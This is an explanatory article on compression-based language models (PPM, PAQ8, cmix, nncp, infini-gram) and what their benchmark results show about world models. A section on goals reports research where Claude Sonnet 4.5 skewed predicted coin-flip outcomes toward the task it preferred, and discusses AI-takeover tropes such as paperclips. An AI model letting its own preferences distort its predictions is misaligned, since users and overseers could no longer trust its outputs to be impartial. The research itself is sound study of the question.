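# What compression-based language models show about world models in next-token predictors

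## Prediction, compression and what a predictor may contain

A next-token predictor takes a sequence of symbols and assigns a probability to each symbol that could come next. The symbols may be bits, bytes, letters or the word pieces that engineers call tokens. Large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants, are the best-known examples. File compressors also contain predictors, and did so decades before large language models existed.

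Researchers disagree about what a good predictor must contain. Some think a network that predicts text only reproduces surface patterns in its training data. Others think it can predict well only by forming an internal model of whatever produced the text, such as the position on a chessboard or the mood of a reviewer. Some also ask whether training on prediction could leave a network with goals of its own. Compressors are relevant to this dispute because they also predict text, but use simpler methods that are mostly chosen by hand. In 1999, the compression researcher Matt Mahoney proposed accurate prediction of the next character as the litmus test of artificial intelligence, and noted that this task is equivalent to compression. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026) cite his conclusion that compression, "like AI, is still unsolved", in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*.

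### Why a predictor is a compressor

Most compressors that aim for the smallest possible file combine a model, which assigns probabilities to the next symbol, with a coder, which uses those probabilities to turn the file into bits. The coder is usually an arithmetic coder, which represents the whole file as a single number between 0 and 1. It finds that number by narrowing an interval with each symbol, in proportion to the symbol's probability.

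Knoll and de Freitas (2011), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Predictive Coding with PAQ*, give the example of encoding the file "ABA" with an alphabet of A, B and C. The predictor starts by giving each letter a probability of 1/3. The first letter is A, so the coder keeps the first third of the line from 0 to 1. For the second letter, the predictor gives A a probability of 1/2 and B and C 1/4 each. The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1/3 in those proportions and keeps B's part, from 1/6 to 1/4. For the last letter, A again has a probability of 1/2, which leaves the interval from 1/6 to 5/24. Any number in that interval identifies the file. The decoder runs an identical predictor, finds which letter's part of the line contains the number, passes that letter back to the predictor and repeats.

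The width of the final interval is the product of the three probabilities, 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/24, and picking out an interval that narrow takes about −log₂(1/24) = 4.58 bits. Knoll and de Freitas manage with three bits, "001", but only because they store the length of the file separately. A code that stands on its own needs six, for instance 001011. For a sequence x_1 … x_n the ideal length is

−Σ log₂ p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1)) bits,

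with the sum running over every position t. Given exact arithmetic, an arithmetic coder comes within two bits of this for the entire file, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain. The coder is therefore close to perfect already, and nearly all the difference between one such compressor and another lies in the predictions.

Each term of the sum is the log loss on one symbol, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of one in a thousand gives about ten. The average loss per byte of text is called bits per byte, and lower is better. A predictor that gives all 256 byte values equal probability scores eight. The common compressor gzip reduces one gigabyte of English Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, or 2.6 bits per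 byte. A predictor that is confident and wrong can score above eight. Delétang and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) on Wikipedia alone and then used it to compress photographs, and the output was 216 per cent of the original size.

Developers of language models minimise exactly this log loss in pretraining, so "trained to predict the next token" and "trained to compress" describe the same objective. A compressor can also be used as a predictor. To do this, one appends each candidate byte in turn to the text so far, compresses the result, and counts the bits the candidate adds. A candidate that adds k bits gets a probability proportional to 2^(−k). Delétang and colleagues used gzip in this way to generate images, continuing rows of pixels from photographs. The continuations were incoherent, and noisier than those from Chinchilla,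 a language model with 70 billion parameters.

### Predicting by counting

The simplest way to estimate probabilities is to count what happened before. An n-gram model predicts the next symbol from counts of what has followed the last n−1 symbols. In "abracadabra", the letter a is followed by b twice, c once and d once, so a model with n = 2 would give b a probability of one half after an a. It would give z a probability of zero, and encoding a z there would take infinitely many bits, so practical schemes reserve some probability for symbols that haven't yet appeared in that context.

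Prediction by partial matching, or PPM, does this by keeping tables for several context lengths and reserving a share of the probability in each for an "escape" to the next shorter context. In the version that Knoll and de Freitas tabulate, the entry for "a" gives 2/7 to "b", 1/7 each to "c" and "d", and 3/7 to the escape. Suppose PPM predicts the letter after the whole word, starting from the last two letters, "ra". Only "c" has followed "ra", and only once, so "c" gets 1/2 and the other 1/2 passes to the entry for "a", where the share for "b" is 1/2 × 2/7 = 1/7.

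These tables record only letters. Even so, PPM programs dominated many compression benchmarks in the 1990s. PAQ8 and later cmix, which blend the predictions of many small models, then overtook them.

### Starting empty and starting trained

A PPM compressor starts with empty tables and fills them as it reads the file. The decompressor rebuilds the same tables as it decodes, so they don't need to be stored with the file. A pretrained language model, however, starts with parameters fitted to other text, and the file can't be decoded without them, so a fair comparison must include the model's size. Under the general rule, which statisticians call minimum description length, the best model is the one that minimizes the length of its own description plus the length of the data's description given the model.

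Counting the model's own size can change the result completely. Chinchilla 70B compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of its original size. But the model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and when Delétang and colleagues include this, the compressed size rises to 14,008 per cent of the original. Adding the full model size is harsh, because the same model could compress thousands of other files. The 8.3 per cent figure, however, is generous, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia and some of the compression may come from memorised articles.

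Contests deal with the problem by counting everything toward the size. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by the combined size of the compressed gigabyte and the decompressor. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest in which the weights and the training code together had to fit into 16 megabytes, with the loss measured on text outside the training set. Another solution is to send the training program instead of the trained weights and let the receiver repeat the training. The program nncp does this with a transformer that starts from random weights and learns from the file while compressing it, so transformers, like counting methods, can start with nothing learned.

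How well a predictor compresses text depends on how much text it has already processed, as well as on its size. LZMA2, the compressor in 7zip, reduces the Wikipedia gigabyte to 23.0 per cent of its original size when it can use the whole file. Delétang and colleagues also cut the file into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed each piece separately, as they had to do for Chinchilla, and LZMA2 then reduced the file only to 50.0 per cent. Chinchilla leads LZMA2 by almost 42 percentage points when both compress separate pieces, but by less than 15 when LZMA2 can use the whole file. Giving LZMA2 more text therefore removes nearly two thirds of the gap.

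Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, built a system that fits neither description well. They trained a 300-million-parameter transformer only on artificial byte sequences that contained no human language. Each sequence came from a newly drawn random system of a few dozen hidden variables that update one another. They then froze the weights and gave the network Wikipedia in six languages. Its loss starts at eight bits per byte, as for an empty compressor, and falls to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes of context. The network begins with no knowledge of English or Hindi, but training has already given it a procedure for picking up regularities from a sequence.

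### What "purely compression-based" can mean

Transformers and compressors minimise the same loss, so the phrase "purely compression-based" distinguishes them only if it refers to how a predictor computes its probabilities. A count-based predictor computes them from stored counts of what followed earlier contexts, and a programmer chooses which kinds of context to count, such as the last three letters or the current word. In a learned predictor, training also finds the features. If a transformer has an internal feature that tracks whether a quotation is still open, that feature arose during training because it lowered the loss.

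The difference between the two is a matter of degree. PAQ8 works largely from counts, but it learns the weights it uses to combine its predictions. Conversely, some language models of 2026 have a built-in n-gram table. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) examined three of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and LongCat-Flash-Lite. These models use the most recent tokens to look up rows in a very large table, much as an n-gram model does. But the rows hold learned vectors instead of counts, and later layers process these vectors further.

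Han and colleagues also disabled the tables by making every lookup return zero. DeepSeek's score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 44.2 to 20.9, while its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 96.4 to 95.8. LongCat's GSM8K score fell from 90.8 to 13.0, which looks more like general damage to a network that depended on its table for everything than a loss of stored facts. The results therefore don't support a general division in which the table stores facts and the network handles reasoning.

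### Three tests of a world model

A world model here means an internal state that represents the hidden situation behind the text, changes as that situation changes, and contributes to the predictions. Accurate prediction does not establish that a system has one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives criteria that concern the inside of the system. It points out that a program could predict the board in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a table of move sequences, and that crediting such a program with a model of the game would be unhelpful.

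In the first test, researchers train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to recover the hidden quantity from the network's activations. The probe has to be simple, since a powerful one could compute the answer by itself. Li and colleagues add two conditions to rule out trivial successes. The quantity must not be equally easy to read from the raw input, and the task must not already require it as output.

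The condition on the input is stricter than it sounds, because simple counts of which words occur near one another already contain, in roughly linear form, relations such as that between a country and its capital. A probe that finds geography inside a language model may therefore have found something that was already in the data. Li and colleagues give a second example, from the theory of dynamical systems. If a system has d hidden dimensions and an observer records a single number at each step, 2d+1 successive readings are generally enough to reconstruct the full state. An n-gram model also meets the condition poorly. Apart from its counts, its state is just the last n−1 symbols, so a probe could learn nothing from that state that it could not learn from the text.

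A state that can be read from a network may still have no effect on its predictions, so the second test is to change the state and see whether the predictions change accordingly. The classic case is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They found one neuron whose activation followed the sentiment of the review. When they fixed it at one value, the network produced positive text, and at another value, negative text. The neuron did not determine the next character by itself, so in the terms of Li and colleagues it is a causal but incomplete world model.

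The third test is whether the state still works on unfamiliar sequences. A lookup table fails this test, and many people care about world models because of this ability to generalize. Li and colleagues do not require it in their basic definition. They allow for "local" world models, which work only in some domain, and suspect that general-purpose systems will have only local ones. If a predictor passes the other two tests but fails on unfamiliar inputs, the claim that it has a world model may only need to be narrowed to familiar inputs.

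### Modelling an agent, imitating one and having a goal

People write text for reasons, so modeling people can help a predictor of text. To model an agent is to represent its beliefs or aims internally and use them in prediction. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses a story that a base model (a language model with pretraining only) completed. Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and David writes a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that producing this ending requires a model of what both characters want, much as a novelist needs one. They infer this from the output, and confirming it would require probes and interventions.

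Imitating an agent requires only that the output resemble what an agent would write. An n-gram model built from letters of complaint will eventually print "I demand a refund", even though nothing in the model wants a refund.

An internal objective is a goal represented inside the trained system that guides its choice among outputs. It may differ from the training objective. Marks and colleagues describe agency roughly as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring the preferred states about, though they concede that no well-established definition exists. The literature on learned optimisers uses a narrower notion, which requires the system itself to search through options. A goal can also be in an outer program, the code around a predictor that turns its probabilities into actions. For example, a planner that uses a predictor to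 pick the move with the highest expected score pursues a goal even if the predictor does not.

Text that a model predicts for a character can easily be mistaken for evidence of the model's own objective. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the start of a private train of thought in which it was about to name a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips". They take this to be a plausible continuation of a story about a sinister AI. Paperclips are the stock example in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's later training rewarded that goal.

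Whether there is ever more than that behind the character remains open. On what Marks and colleagues call the operating-system view, the network is a neutral engine that runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated character. On the opposite view, the shoggoth view, named after a fictional alien monster, the network has aims of its own and plays the character. In one experiment bearing on this question, they wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would assign the model either a task it prefers or one it dislikes, and had the model continue the message from just before the result. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a probability of 88 per cent to the side that led to the preferred task and 1 per cent to the other. Its base model typically gave the two sides nearly equal probabilities. Something about the assistant's preferences had affected text outside its own replies,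 and this effect came with the later training rather than with pretraining on prediction. Marks and colleagues do not think that such findings settle the question.

### What a comparison can show

If a transformer and a count-based predictor share an ability, the ability alone is no evidence that the transformer has learned inner structure, because counts are enough to produce it. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich tested both kinds of predictor on data other than text. Their transformer reached 1.94 bits per byte on DNA, and a model that counted pairs of adjacent symbols as it went along reached 1.99. The gap was much larger on source code, where the transformer reached 1.54 and the pair-counting model 3.76. But PPMd, a strong member of the PPM family, reached 1.82 on source code. Better counting therefore closes almost nine tenths of the gap, and that part is not evidence that the transformer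 learned something about programs.

None of this shows that the transformer works by counting. Two systems can get similar scores in different ways, and researchers may still find a world model in one of them by combining a probe with an intervention.

The reverse case, in which the count-based predictor lacks the ability, is harder to interpret. Learned features may explain the difference, but the older program may also have had less data, as LZMA2 did on its 2,048-byte pieces, or much less computation. In Mahoney's table, a PPM program takes 880 nanoseconds per byte of Wikipedia, and nncp takes about 242,000. The older program's architecture may also discard information the task needs. A five-gram model cannot supply a name from the previous page because the name lies outside its window, and this failure shows nothing about how a transformer represents people. Attributing the difference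 to learned features requires either a comparison in which data, computation and access to earlier text are roughly equal, or evidence from inside the network.

Even a well-matched comparison between a transformer and a table of counts would not settle whether the transformer has internal objectives. The table presumably has none. If only the transformer produces text that seems planned, it may be pursuing a goal, but it may equally be modelling someone who has one.

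## Context mixing against a transformer on one gigabyte of Wikipedia

Mahoney's benchmark is a fairly even contest between counting and learned features, because the score includes the decompressor's size and so large pretrained weights don't help. The two leading programs in the March 2026 table are nncp, by Fabrice Bellard, and cmix, by Byron Knoll. nncp is a transformer that trains on the text as it compresses it. cmix blends the predictions of about two thousand small models, most of which rely on counts. Their results differ by less than one per cent.

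Whether the two programs' similar results mean that they understand the text to a similar degree depends on how they get those results. The design of cmix comes largely from PAQ8, an older program that is easier to describe.

### How PAQ8 predicts a bit

PAQ8 belongs to a series of open-source compressors that Mahoney started in 2000 and many other programmers have extended. Knoll and de Freitas worked out much of its design from the source code of one version, paq8l, because nobody had published a full description.

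The program predicts one bit at a time, so it makes eight predictions for each byte. For every bit, 552 models each give a probability that the bit will be 1. Most look up what followed the current context earlier in the file, as PPM does. Unlike PPM, some use contexts with gaps, so a single changed letter does not prevent a match. Others are meant for particular kinds of data, such as images or spreadsheets.

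A mixer then combines the 552 probabilities. Its first layer has 3,080 nodes in seven sets, and each node has its own weight for every model. PAQ8 uses one node from each set for each bit. In four sets, a single recent byte determines the node. In a fifth, the choice depends on how long a stretch of the latest text matches something earlier in the file, and the last two sets use combinations of recent bytes. The program can therefore rely on one group of models after a space and on another after an angle bracket. PAQ8 uses only 3,864 of the layer's 1,700,160 weights for each bit, which makes the mixer fast enough to be practical.

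Each chosen node computes its own probability π that the next bit is 1:

π = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)).

Here x is the list of the models' predictions, w is the node's list of weights, and w·x is the sum of each prediction times its weight. Once the actual bit y is known, the node corrects its weights:

w ← w − η(π − y)x.

The step size η is a small constant. This rule is gradient descent on the log loss, −[y ln π + (1 − y) ln(1 − π)], whose gradient with respect to the weights is (π − y)x.

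Suppose there are only two models, each with a weight of 0.5, and they assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to the next bit being 1. cmix, which has the same kind of node, first converts each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives 2.20 and 0.41 here. The weighted sum is 1.30, so π is 0.79. If the bit is 1 and η is 0.02, the weights rise to 0.509 and 0.502. If the bit is 0, they fall to 0.465 and 0.494. The more confident model's weight changes more in both cases. Because η never shrinks, the weights keep changing, and the mixer can adjust when the text changes subject.

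A final node combines the seven results, using seven weights and the same rule. PAQ8 trains each node in the first layer only to predict the next bit on its own. The error at the output does not change the first layer, as it would in an ordinary neural network, so the mixer cannot develop an internal feature, such as "this quotation is still open", for the final node to use.

In the last step, PAQ8 corrects the mixer's probability using a table that Knoll and de Freitas call an adaptive probability map. It looks up the probability together with a short context and reads off a revised probability. PAQ8 adjusts the table after every bit, so if the mixer keeps giving 0.9 in a context where the bit is 1 only 80 per cent of the time, the entry moves towards 0.8. The correction typically reduces prediction error by about 1 per cent.

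When a program of this kind tracks a hidden state of the text, a programmer has usually written the code for it. In 2006, for example, Rudi Cilibrasi added a model of nested parentheses and brackets to PAQ8. Mahoney records that at the highest memory setting this reduced the compressed size of the first 100 megabytes of the Wikipedia file from 18.08 to 17.92 million bytes, or by 0.8 per cent. Bracket depth is a hidden state in that a reader has to remember it, but tracking it saves very little space.

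### What cmix adds

Knoll's *CMIX* describes version 20 of cmix, which has 2,090 models, most of them taken from PAQ8 and its relatives, and three layers of mixing weights. Before compression starts, a preprocessor replaces common English words with short codes. The larger change is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent neural network that reads the text byte by byte and updates a list of numbers at each step. Training determines what those numbers record, because here errors do flow back through earlier steps. The LSTM also receives the predictions of a PPM model and sends its own predictions to the mixer.

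The compressor cmix is a mostly count-based predictor with a small learned predictor inside. Bellard (2019) observes in *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* that the best compressors already used neural networks, but mostly to mix statistics from hand-coded models. An LSTM can also find features that no programmer chose.

Adding an LSTM to cmix improved compression by only 1 per cent, but that figure clearly understates what an LSTM can learn from this file, because it measures only what the network adds to hundreds of models that already predict most of the same things. Version 11 of cmix, the last without an LSTM, compressed the gigabyte to 123,150,215 bytes including the decompressor. Version 12, which introduced the LSTM, reached 121,894,377 bytes and took about 50 per cent longer to run. Switching on the optional LSTM in paq8px, a PAQ8 variant, saves 1.4 per cent. Knoll's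 jax-compress, which entered the benchmark in March 2026, relies on an LSTM for its predictions and compresses the file to about 113.4 million bytes, well below cmix version 11, although it also uses much more computation and borrows a better ordering of the articles.

### The benchmark and the prize

The table gives selected results from Mahoney's benchmark. Sizes include the decompressor, and bits per byte are eight times the size divided by one billion.

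| Program | Method | Size in bytes | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| nncp 3.2 | transformer trained during compression | 107,261,318 | 0.858 |
| cmix 21 | context mixing with an LSTM | 108,244,767 | 0.866 |
| fx2-cmix | reduced cmix, tuned to this file | 110,351,665 | 0.883 |
| cmix 11 | context mixing without an LSTM | 123,150,215 | 0.985 |
| durilca'kingsize | PPM with a dictionary | 127,784,888 | 1.022 |
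| gzip | references to repeated strings | 322,630,796 | 2.581 |

Cmix 11 has the best result of any context-mixing program that clearly doesn't use a recurrent network. Phda9 did better, at 116,587,793 bytes, but its source code has not been released, so it may use one.

The PPM entry, durilca'kingsize, is more surprising because it achieves about 90 per cent of nncp's improvement in compression over gzip while taking about 1,400 nanoseconds per byte, compared with 620,000 for cmix. It comes with a large word list and works only on this benchmark, so it is more than a plain table of letter counts. Still, it shows that a program can predict much of the file by counting, given well-prepared text and 13 gigabytes of memory.

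The order of the top two, cmix and nncp, depends on the length of the file. On the first 100 megabytes, cmix produces 14,623,723 bytes and nncp 14,915,298, or 1.170 and 1.193 bits per byte without the decompressors. On a much shorter text, the 152-kilobyte *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from a standard test set, *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) reports 1.63 bits per byte for cmix and 3.96 for nncp, which does worse than gzip. This is probably because cmix's counts become useful as soon as a phrase repeats, whereas nncp has to train about 199 million parameters from random values.

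By the end of the gigabyte, nncp's lead over cmix is probably larger than its 0.9 per cent lead on the whole file. Subtracting each program's 100-megabyte result from its full result leaves about 0.815 bits per byte for nncp on the remaining 900 megabytes and 0.830 for cmix, a lead of nearly 2 per cent. This is only a rough estimate, because cmix rearranges the articles of the full file before compressing it.

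Neither program could win the Hutter Prize, which the AI researcher Marcus Hutter has funded since 2006 for compressing Wikipedia. Entrants may not use a graphics card, and they are limited to one processor core, less than 10 gigabytes of memory and roughly 50 hours, depending on the machine. nncp needs a graphics card, and cmix uses about 31 gigabytes of memory. An entrant whose compressed file is x per cent smaller than the record receives x per cent of €500,000, with a minimum improvement of 1 per cent.

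At the end of April 2026, fx2-cmix, by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll, still held the record in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. Its total, set in September 2024, is 110,793,128 bytes, slightly more than in the benchmark because the prize also counts the compressor. Orav and Knoll received €7,950, which brought the total paid out since 2006 to €37,895. The next winner has to get below 109,685,197 bytes. By August 2026 there was another submission, *cmix-obias*, which is based on fx2-cmix but has a larger LSTM and an additional 23-kilobyte correction network with pretrained weights.

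Much of the winning program is linguistic knowledge in hand-written code. In *fx2-cmix*, Orav and Knoll (2024) describe a component that strips words to their stems and labels some of them by part of speech, such as article or conjunction. The program keeps several running lists of recent words. It clears one at the end of each sentence and another at the end of each paragraph, and leaves conjunctions and articles out of some lists so that the remaining words are closer together. Orav and Knoll also used a pretrained neural network to turn each Wikipedia article into a list of 1,024 numbers, then used these lists to place articles on similar subjects next to each other. This gives the counts more relevant recent text to draw on. The network isn't part of the submission, but the result depends partly on what the network had learned from other text.

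### PAQ8 continues Jules Verne

Knoll and de Freitas modified PAQ8 to show the most likely continuation as a user types, and trained it on Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*.

After the single letter "M", PAQ8 produced "May the contemplation of so many wonders extinguish the spirit of vengeance in him!", a sentence from the last chapter of Verne's novel. After "My", it wrote that the narrator and his companions "had decided to escape as soon as the vessel came close enough" for them to be heard. PAQ8 has no planner, but it could print a first-person escape plan because the novel's narrator has one.

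PAQ8 does worse when the user departs from the book. Knoll typed "My name is B", and PAQ8 continued with "ay of Bengal, the seas of the East Indies". The spelling is perfect and each piece is correct English, but the continuation names a bay instead of a person. PAQ8 completed "My name is Byron K" with Keeling Island, which "disappeared below the horizon". With one more letter, "Kn", it produced "Know how the skiff escaped from the Maelstrom's fearsome eddies". The program follows a match between the latest letters and the novel, even though the sentence has already made clear that a name is due.

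PAQ8 does adapt in context, learning the name from a single example. After "My name is Byron Knoll. My name is B", it supplied "yron Knoll" and then repeated the whole sentence again and again. The repetition is a drawback of learning during generation, because each sentence PAQ8 writes makes it more likely to write the same one again. Mahoney notes that gmix, Knoll's successor to cmix, can switch learning off during generation to avoid such loops.

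In a second session, with the LaTeX source of a machine-learning textbook, the program completed "Fi" as "Figure", followed by a correctly formed reference to one of the book's figures. Knoll and de Freitas, who call these observations preliminary, conclude that PAQ8 captures some syntax and even some semantic information. The syntax is plain to see. The evidence for semantics is weaker, because the most meaningful completions are also the ones most likely to come straight from the training text. (They also turned the predictor into a rock-paper-scissors player that usually beats people.)

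### Pretrained models and the size dispute

Tacconelli's Nacrith, by contrast, uses SmolLM2-135M, a transformer already trained on a large amount of text, along with a small n-gram model that learns from the file. It compresses *Alice* to 17,458 bytes, or 0.918 bits per byte, compared with 31,076 bytes for cmix. But Tacconelli's total excludes the transformer, which takes up about 500 megabytes, over three thousand times the size of the book.

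Hutter objects to this way of counting in the questions and answers of the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*. A one-gigabyte decompressor could contain the Wikipedia file and print it, giving a compressed size of zero. Testing on separate text doesn't reliably fix this, because text from the internet appears in many places and a large enough network may have seen the test set. His solution for large networks is to train them during compression, as nncp does. According to *The Hutter Prize*, from the podcast CoRecursive, a language model can therefore beat every record without winning the prize.

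Tacconelli replies, as others in the field do, that one copy of the model serves any number of files. On the first 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, Nacrith uses 0.939 bits per byte and cmix 1.17, a saving of about 29 megabytes for every gigabyte of text. At that rate, the saving would equal the model's 500 megabytes after about 17 gigabytes. This assumes files of about 100 megabytes, since cmix compresses longer files better.

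Hutter's total measures how much structure a program can find in one file, while the compressed size without the model measures how well a predictor performs using everything it has already learned. The second figure is the relevant one for judging what a trained language model contains, provided that the model has not memorised the test text.

Tacconelli concedes that *Alice* and Wikipedia are almost certainly in SmolLM2's training data, so he also compressed a British government report on deprivation from October 2025, a year after the model's release. Nacrith reached 0.723 bits per byte and cmix 1.148. SmolLM2 could not have memorized the report itself, but the government had published earlier editions, including one in 2019, and some of their wording may have been in the training data. That alone probably doesn't explain the 37 per cent gap.

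The transformer accounts for only part of the gap. Tacconelli built the system up in steps and measured each on *Alice*. The transformer with a simple arithmetic coder scored 1.861 bits per byte, which is worse than cmix. The problem was the coder, which divided probability into only 65,536 units and had to assign at least one to each of the model's 49,152 tokens. This minimum used three quarters of the probability and added up to two bits per token. Using finer units lowered the score to 1.358, a small correction learned from the file lowered it to 1.341, and the n-gram model lowered it to 0.940. When the n-gram model is confident, Nacrith uses it alone and skips the transformer.

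### Nearly equal loss, nearly equal understanding?

There is a serious argument for taking loss as a measure of understanding. Hutter illustrates it by blanking out twelve words in a passage about HTML and XML documents. Somebody who knows no English could fill in a few of them by matching patterns, such as "HTML" and "XML" before the word "documents". To fill the blank in "there are [7] types", the reader has to recognize and count the two types that follow. Another blank, "SGML", requires knowledge of markup languages. Words that a reader can guess need fewer bits, so understanding lowers the loss.

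The reverse inference, from loss to understanding, is much weaker. Nacrith's improvement from 1.861 to 1.358 bits per byte came entirely from the coder, while the network's knowledge of English stayed the same. On the government report, Tacconelli also ran another compressor, FineZip, with the same SmolLM2 network. FineZip used 0.977 bits per byte and Nacrith used 0.723. If the same network can produce scores that far apart, two very different predictors can produce scores 1 per cent apart.

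An average also hides where the savings come from. Knoll and de Freitas compared PAQ8 with one of the best PPM programs on a standard set of fourteen files, and PAQ8 reduced the average from 2.04 to 1.73 bits per byte. But the figure for Thomas Hardy's novel *Far from the Madding Crowd* fell only from 2.14 to 2.01, while the figure for a black-and-white bitmap fell from 0.70 to 0.35. A reader who saw only the average would overestimate PAQ8's advantage on English text.

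The Wikipedia file has the same problem to a lesser degree. According to Hutter, about a quarter of it is tables, links, XML and similar material. In *The Hutter Prize*, a talk on the contest, Fraser (2026) notes that the winning programs often exploit this formatting and the conventions of English Wikipedia, and admits that nobody knows how they really win: "Are they learning syntax? Semantics? Or just formatting?" He also doubts that deep understanding helps in such a contest, because it makes the model more complex and saves too few bits to make up for it. That seems right for rules that somebody has to write and store in the decompressor. It applies less to nncp, whose learned weights add nothing to the final size, though learning them takes time and data.

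A useful ability may have only a small effect on compressed size. At about six bytes per word, the file contains roughly 125 million words of ordinary text. An ability that saves ten bits on one word in a thousand would therefore save about 156,000 bytes. nncp's lead over cmix is 983,449 bytes, more than six times as much. A program could lack such an ability and make up for it with slightly better predictions of link syntax. Two programs with equal totals could therefore have equal understanding or differ greatly in abilities the text seldom tests.

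nncp nearly ties with cmix, but it has learned from only one gigabyte of text and its score includes its errors from the start of training, so the result doesn't show that counting has almost caught up with large language models. SmolLM2 has fewer parameters than nncp, yet with a precise enough coder it needs 1.358 bits per byte on *Alice* without the n-gram model, compared with 3.96 for nncp. The difference comes mostly from SmolLM2's earlier training text, which may have included *Alice*. nncp may lack abilities that appear only after far more training, and if so, a program can match its score without having those abilities.

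A more informative comparison would report loss separately for different kinds of symbol, such as closing brackets, names mentioned a page earlier, or the number in "there are two types". If cmix matched nncp on markup but did worse on such names and numbers, the near tie in the totals would be due to Wikipedia's particular mix of content.

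## An n-gram model built from trillions of words

nncp and cmix both learn from a single gigabyte, so their near tie leaves open how far counting would get with as much text as a large language model has. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built an n-gram model on that scale. Their indexes cover five trillion tokens, and the model has no fixed n. It always uses the longest stretch of preceding text that it can find in its corpus.

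### Finding the longest match

An ordinary n-gram model stores a table with a count for every sequence of n tokens in its corpus, and the table grows almost exponentially with n. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table with n = 5 would take up 28 terabytes. Infini-gram stores the text itself instead of counts, along with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

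Liu and colleagues illustrate the suffix array with the string "aabaca". With the letters numbered from 1 to 6, the suffixes in alphabetical order are "a" (position 6), "aabaca" (1), "abaca" (2), "aca" (4), "baca" (3) and "ca" (5), so the array is 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Suffixes that start with the same letters are next to each other. To count the occurrences of "a", the program finds the first and last suffixes that start with "a" and counts the entries in that block, which here is four. It uses binary search, which halves the remaining list at each step, so searching a trillion entries takes about forty steps. Counting a sequence of any length in the 1.4-trillion-token corpus takes about 20 milliseconds, without a graphics card. The index occupies seven bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes.

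To predict the next token, infini-gram finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus. If s is that ending, the probability of a token w is

P(w) = count(s followed by w) / count(s).

Suppose the corpus is "aabaca" and the prompt is "cba". The sequence "cba" never occurs, so the model uses "ba", which occurs once and is followed by "c". It therefore gives "c" a probability of 1. A model that used only the last letter would give "a", "b" and "c" equal probabilities, because each follows "a" once. In the real corpus, the words "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" occur 42 times and the next word is always "Approach", because the full phrase is the title of a textbook.

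PPM reserves some probability for symbols that have not yet followed a context, but infini-gram doesn't. It shortens the context only if the context is missing from the corpus. Any token that never followed the matched context therefore gets zero probability, and if that token comes next, the log loss is infinite. Infini-gram can't work as a compressor on its own, so Liu and colleagues measured its accuracy instead.

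### How often it is right

The accuracy test used only the part of the index that covers the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources with 360 billion tokens of training text. Liu and colleagues removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. They took 50 held-out documents from each source, cut each to 1,024 tokens, and counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above one half.

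Infini-gram predicted 47 per cent of tokens correctly, compared with 29 per cent for a 5-gram model built from the same text. Accuracy rose with the length of the match and passed 75 per cent when the match had at least 15 tokens, but the median match had only six.

At more than half of the positions, the corpus contained only one continuation of the match, and infini-gram predicted the next token correctly at 75 per cent of these. It must therefore have been correct at no more than about a fifth of the others. Part of this drop comes from the scoring rule, which counts a prediction as wrong if the correct token has a probability below one half, even when that token is the most likely.

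The correct predictions were often the later parts of long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases, and names that had already begun, such as "Trinity College" after "Tr". Infini-gram did badly on the first token of a name, where no earlier letters of the name narrow the options and the correct token depends on which person or place the text is about.

### Mixing counts with a neural network

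Infini-gram and neural networks make different mistakes. Where Llama-2 70B, a leading open model of 2023, gave the actual token almost no probability, infini-gram was still right more than 20 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the two in a weighted average:

P = λ × P(infini-gram) + (1 − λ) × P(network).

They tuned two values of λ on separate text, one for positions where the corpus has a single continuation and one for all others. They report the results as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average log loss per token. A predictor that always splits its probability equally among four tokens, one of which is correct, has a perplexity of 4.

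Adding counts from 1.8 trillion tokens lowered the perplexity of Llama-2 70B on the Pile's test set from 4.65 to 3.95. Liu and colleagues call this a 19 per cent improvement because they measure the distance to a perplexity of 1, the score of a perfect predictor. The loss fell by 11 per cent, from 2.22 to 1.98 bits per token. Their largest improvement, 73 per cent, was on company emails, with a 1.3-billion-parameter network trained only on public-domain text.

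The counts helped most when they came from text that the network had not seen. They improved GPT-2 1.6B, which had not trained on the Pile, by 34 per cent, and GPT-Neo 1.3B, which had trained on it, by 16 per cent. GPT-Neo still improved, so it had not learned everything that the counts contain.

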